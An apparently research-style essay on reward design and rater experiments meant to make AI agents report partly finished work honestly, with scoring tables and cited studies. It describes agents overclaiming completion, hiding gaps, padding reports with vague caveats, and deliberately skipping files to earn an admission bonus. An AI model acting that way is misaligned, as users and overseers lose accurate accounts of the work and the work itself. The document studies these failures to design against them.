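A developer could take 100 partly finished runs and write four reports for each: an overclaim, an omission, a candid report, and a padded report that adds vague caveats to the candid one. Raters would compare two reports at a time, presented as the work of two agents. A random half of the raters would see only the reports. The others would also see a line such as "Files opened: 31 of 40" beside both.

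The main outcome would be how often raters chose the overclaim over the candid report. After choosing, they would estimate how many files each agent had reviewed, which would show whether they believed the claim. Asking for the estimate first might prompt them to think about coverage and affect their choice.

The predictions below use the invented scale from earlier, on which each file reviewed is worth 0.1 points, so a review of all 40 scores 4. The assumed deductions are 2 points for a false statement that the rater recognizes as false, and 0.5 points for an admission if the rater dislikes admissions.

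| What influences raters | Choose the overclaim when they see only the reports | Choose the overclaim when they also see the count |
|---|---|---|
| Only the work they believe the agent did | 71% | 50% |
| The work and a dislike of admissions | 80% | 62% |
| The work and a dislike of false statements | 71% | 12% |
| The work, a dislike of false statements, and a suspicion that 40% of full-coverage claims are false | 44% | 12% |

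The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the change in the overclaim's lead when raters see the count would be informative. If the lead disappears, raters were rewarding the work they thought the agent had done. If it only shrinks, they probably dislike the admission itself. If it reverses, they object to the false claim more than to the admission.

Raters may dislike both admissions and false statements, and these effects could cancel out. Comparing the candid report with the one that doesn't mention the unfinished work would help, since neither contains a false statement. If raters who see the count still prefer the report that leaves it out, they are penalizing the admission. If they prefer the candid report, they may think leaving it out is dishonest or find the disclosure useful.

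The developer could also include some finished reviews with accurate reports, to measure how much raters value the last nine files. The developer could then express the penalty for candor as a number of unread files. On the scale above, a 0.5-point deduction for admitting a gap lowers the agent's score as much as leaving another five files unread.

The experiment would need about 130 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 62% and 50%. It would need more if each rater made several comparisons, because one person's choices tend to be alike.

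Some choices may also be close to random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, to measure how stable that person's answers are.

Reward models and AI judges could score the same pairs, which would show whether they penalize candor more than people do. A company shouldn't send customers false reports about work they depend on, so the human part of the experiment would need volunteers who learn afterward which reports were false.

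### A bonus for admissions and a bonus for accuracy

If the experiment found a penalty for admitting incomplete work, an obvious response would be to reward agents for admitting it. Suppose the work score is the share of files reviewed, so that 31 of 40 earns 0.775 and all 40 earns 1, and an admission adds a bonus, b. An agent that skips nine files and says so earns 0.775 + b, which is more than it would earn by reviewing every file if b exceeds 0.225.

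The problem starts well below that figure, because an agent can choose how much to skip. Leaving out one file lowers its score by only 0.025. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent that opens 39 files and admits to missing one scores 1.075, while an agent that finishes scores 1. Training would teach the agent to leave a small part of every job undone to get the bonus for admitting it.

A better rule pays the bonus for any accurate report, including an accurate report of finished work:

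> total score = share of work done + b × accuracy of the report

Here accuracy is 1 if the report makes no false claims about the work and discloses whatever is missing, and 0 otherwise. With b at 0.3, the two rules give these scores:

| What the agent did and reported | Bonus for admissions only | Bonus for any accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 40 files and said so | 1.000 | 1.300 |
| Opened 31 files and disclosed the gap | 1.075 | 1.075 |
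| Opened 31 files and didn't mention the gap | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Opened 31 files and claimed all 40 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

With the accuracy bonus, finishing scores 0.225 more than a candid report of 31 files, whatever the size of the bonus. The candid report scores more than the overclaim by the full bonus. A developer can therefore strengthen the incentive for honesty by raising the bonus, without weakening the incentive to finish.

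If the work score is pass or fail, the two scores should be added, not multiplied. Multiplying would give every failed run a score of zero, so an agent that failed would gain nothing by admitting it.

Training would also need tasks that agents sometimes fail to finish, because otherwise a claim of full completion would always earn both parts of the score.

### What the grader has to verify

The work score should come from a record of what the agent did, so that the wording of the report can't raise it. Suppose it does, and a separate check flags a share v of overclaims and wrongly flags a share f of candid reports. The expected scores are

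> candid report: 0.775 + b × (1 − f)
>
> overclaim: 0.775 + b × (1 − v)

The candid report scores higher whenever v is greater than f, so even a weak check is enough if it flags overclaims more often than it flags candid reports.

Much more depends on the check if the grader learns about the work from the report. Each overclaim it misses then earns credit for nine unopened files as well as the accuracy bonus. If the check never flags a candid report by mistake, candor pays only when

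> v > 0.225 / (0.225 + b)

This is the checking threshold from the earlier example, with the bonus replacing the deduction for a false statement. If b is 0.3, the grader would have to catch about 43% of overclaims.

Developers can already build part of this system. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent earns the reward only if the test result it reports matches a record it can't edit.

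The grader also has to catch omissions. As in OverclaimBench, software could list the files the agent didn't open, so that an AI judge only has to decide whether the report discloses this.

False alarms could also teach agents to write less. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims. If its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 13% of fully accurate reports with six claims, and in about 36% of those with 20. An agent that lost its whole bonus over one flagged claim could do better by writing shorter, vaguer reports. Giving the bonus only for an accurate account of what the agent did and didn't do would reduce this pressure.

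### How large the bonus can be

A very large bonus can still discourage work if doing more makes accurate reporting harder. An agent that opens the last nine files has more to describe and may make an honest mistake. Finishing scores higher only if the bonus, multiplied by the drop in the chance of an accurate report, is less than 0.225. Stopping early scores higher if that chance drops by more than 75 percentage points when b is 0.3, or by just over 11 points when b is 2.

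A similar problem arises when a model has to answer a question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with the reward

> reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. They proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true chance of being correct. If that chance is p, the expected reward is p², so a better answer always earns more. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly honest about itself but earns nothing.

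The proof requires a limit on the penalty for misplaced confidence. A common alternative, the logarithmic penalty, has no limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence of 50% earns −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer that the model admits is wrong earns zero, so the model would do better by failing on purpose.

In the experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. These were the results with and without the confidence term:

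| | Reward for correct answers only | Reward with the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap on those datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence therefore reduced accuracy very little. This is encouraging for the two-part rule, but Damani and colleagues could compare every answer with a known correct one. An agent's report is often harder to check, and the experiments didn't give the model a long job that it could abandon halfway.

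### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Many popular tests score only the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing false information.

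One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's code change fixes a problem in a software project. The argument applies only partly here, because an agent can submit its best attempt and also disclose what it didn't finish, without changing its score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. Without a stated threshold, the model has to infer how cautious the test's designers want it to be.

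A developer could adapt this to the 40 files by asking the agent to mark each one as reviewed or not reviewed. A true claim to have reviewed a file would earn 1/40 of a point, an admission would earn nothing, and a false claim would lose 9/40 if the grader caught it. An agent that reviewed every file would score 1, and one that admitted skipping nine would score 0.775. An agent that skipped nine but claimed to have reviewed them would score −1.25 if the grader caught all nine false claims. Lying would score worse than admitting on average if the grader caught more than 10% of false claims. The rule would also give an agent that had lost track of its work a reason to check its transcript before claiming to have reviewed a file.

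Kalai and colleagues want the thresholds added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, not only to new tests of honesty. They argue that a few new tests would have little influence while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. A separate test of agents' candor could also have little influence if developers still chose which model to release by completion rate alone.

### What to ask raters

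When people supply the scores, the wording of the question can affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid. After learning the scoring system, people compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points collected so far or by how good the decisions were. The two could conflict, for example when a vehicle collected a coin but drove away from its destination.

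The researchers tried to change which of these standards people used when choosing, not what they valued. Training people to apply either standard made their choices fit that standard significantly better. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices toward points collected, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them toward good decisions.

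These experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. When people trained on one game and then judged another, they continued to apply the simpler standard, but training in the harder standard no longer had a significant effect, possibly because they were tired. In a version of the game with random events, a new question significantly shifted choices toward a standard that the researchers hadn't intended. So a developer would need to test any new instructions on matched pairs before using them to collect training data.

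In another experiment, with about 40 people in each group, simply displaying a route's score under one of the standards made choices follow that standard more closely, even though nobody told participants to use it. This gives some reason to expect that a visible file count would influence raters too. But they would still need to know what to do with an admission. The judge prompt that Lambert reproduces, for example, doesn't explain how to score a disclosed gap. An instruction for the payments review could be:

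Raters should score the work using the list of files the agent opened, then score the report by comparing it with that list. They should lower the report's score if it hides or misstates what is missing, but not because work is missing.

Raters can't follow this if they have no list or no time to read it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge" and not penalizing raters who choose them. They also recommend concrete scoring guides and a separate rating for each quality. They did not test whether these changes produce better reward models, but they cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed people's answers.

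If the developer discards "cannot judge" answers, the remaining scores will come disproportionately from raters who felt able to judge, including some who believed the overclaim. It would be better to send the reports that received those answers to someone who can see the transcript.

### What to ask users

A product could separate the two judgments with a short form:

| Question | Possible answers |
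|---|---|
| How much of what you asked for did the agent do? | All, most, some, none, not sure |
| Did its final message match what you found? | Yes; it left out a problem; it claimed something untrue; I haven't checked |

A user who received the candid report could answer "most" about the work and "yes" about the report. The company could then train the agent to do more of the work without teaching it to hide what it left undone. If the agent overclaimed, a user who hadn't checked the work could say so, whereas a thumbs-up from that user would have counted as approval of both the work and the report.

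Many users won't complete a form, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. The company could instead ask a small random sample of users and compare their answers with the agent's transcripts.

### When raters still mix the two scores

Raters may ignore the instructions and give a low report score to any agent that left work undone. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but they still missed most factual errors in authoritative texts, so written instructions don't guarantee that raters will follow them.

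Matched pairs of reports can show whether raters are keeping the two scores separate. A candid report and an overclaim about the same work should get the same work score. Accurate reports of 31 and 40 files should get the same report score, because both are true. If a rater consistently gives the accurate report of 31 files a lower report score, they are still penalizing the missing work. The developer could retrain that rater, or let software score the claim about how many files the agent reviewed and ask people only about the quality of the review.

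### Too many caveats

An agent could also keep its accuracy bonus by writing statements that nobody can disprove. "I may have missed problems in any of these files" is true of almost every review, but the user still wouldn't know which nine files to check. If the grader looked only for exaggeration, an agent could say it reviewed 28 files when it had reviewed 31.

The accuracy score therefore has to penalize reports that understate the work as well as those that overstate it. The grader should require the correct count and the names of the missing files, and give no credit for general warnings. The padded reports in the matched-pair experiment would show whether raters reward vague caveats. If they do, training on their choices could replace overclaims with so many caveats that users can't find the one warning that matters.

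Reward models have already overcorrected in this way for length. Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 170 words, with longer versions averaging about 480. Developers had curated the training data of several newer reward models to remove a preference for long answers. Some of those models penalized length so much that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

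Agents can also be too cautious about their own conclusions. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent forecasting whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent calculated about 1.34 million voters from the primary turnout and the usual ratio between primary and general election turnout. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance of passing 1.3 million. More than 2 million people voted.

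The example came from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The agent's doubt about a narrow margin was also reasonable, even if 25% was too low. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence could make models unwilling to state well-supported conclusions, but it didn't test that explanation. An agent would make a similar mistake in a report if it opened all 40 files, found a real flaw in the refund code, and described it so tentatively that the user ignored it.

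### Users who want the work finished

Users may reasonably object that they wanted a full review, not an honest account of a partial one. They can still value the full review more under the accuracy bonus. The bonus doesn't change the reward for reviewing the last nine files, so an agent that can finish should still do so.

The work score may be too low, however, if the developer also deducts points for time or computing. Suppose the agent loses 0.03 points for the time it takes to read each file but gains only 0.025 in its work score. It would score higher by stopping early, and the accuracy bonus would only ensure that it reported doing so. To get the remaining files read, the developer would have to award more points for completed work or deduct fewer for the time it takes. Removing the bonus wouldn't make the agent read them.
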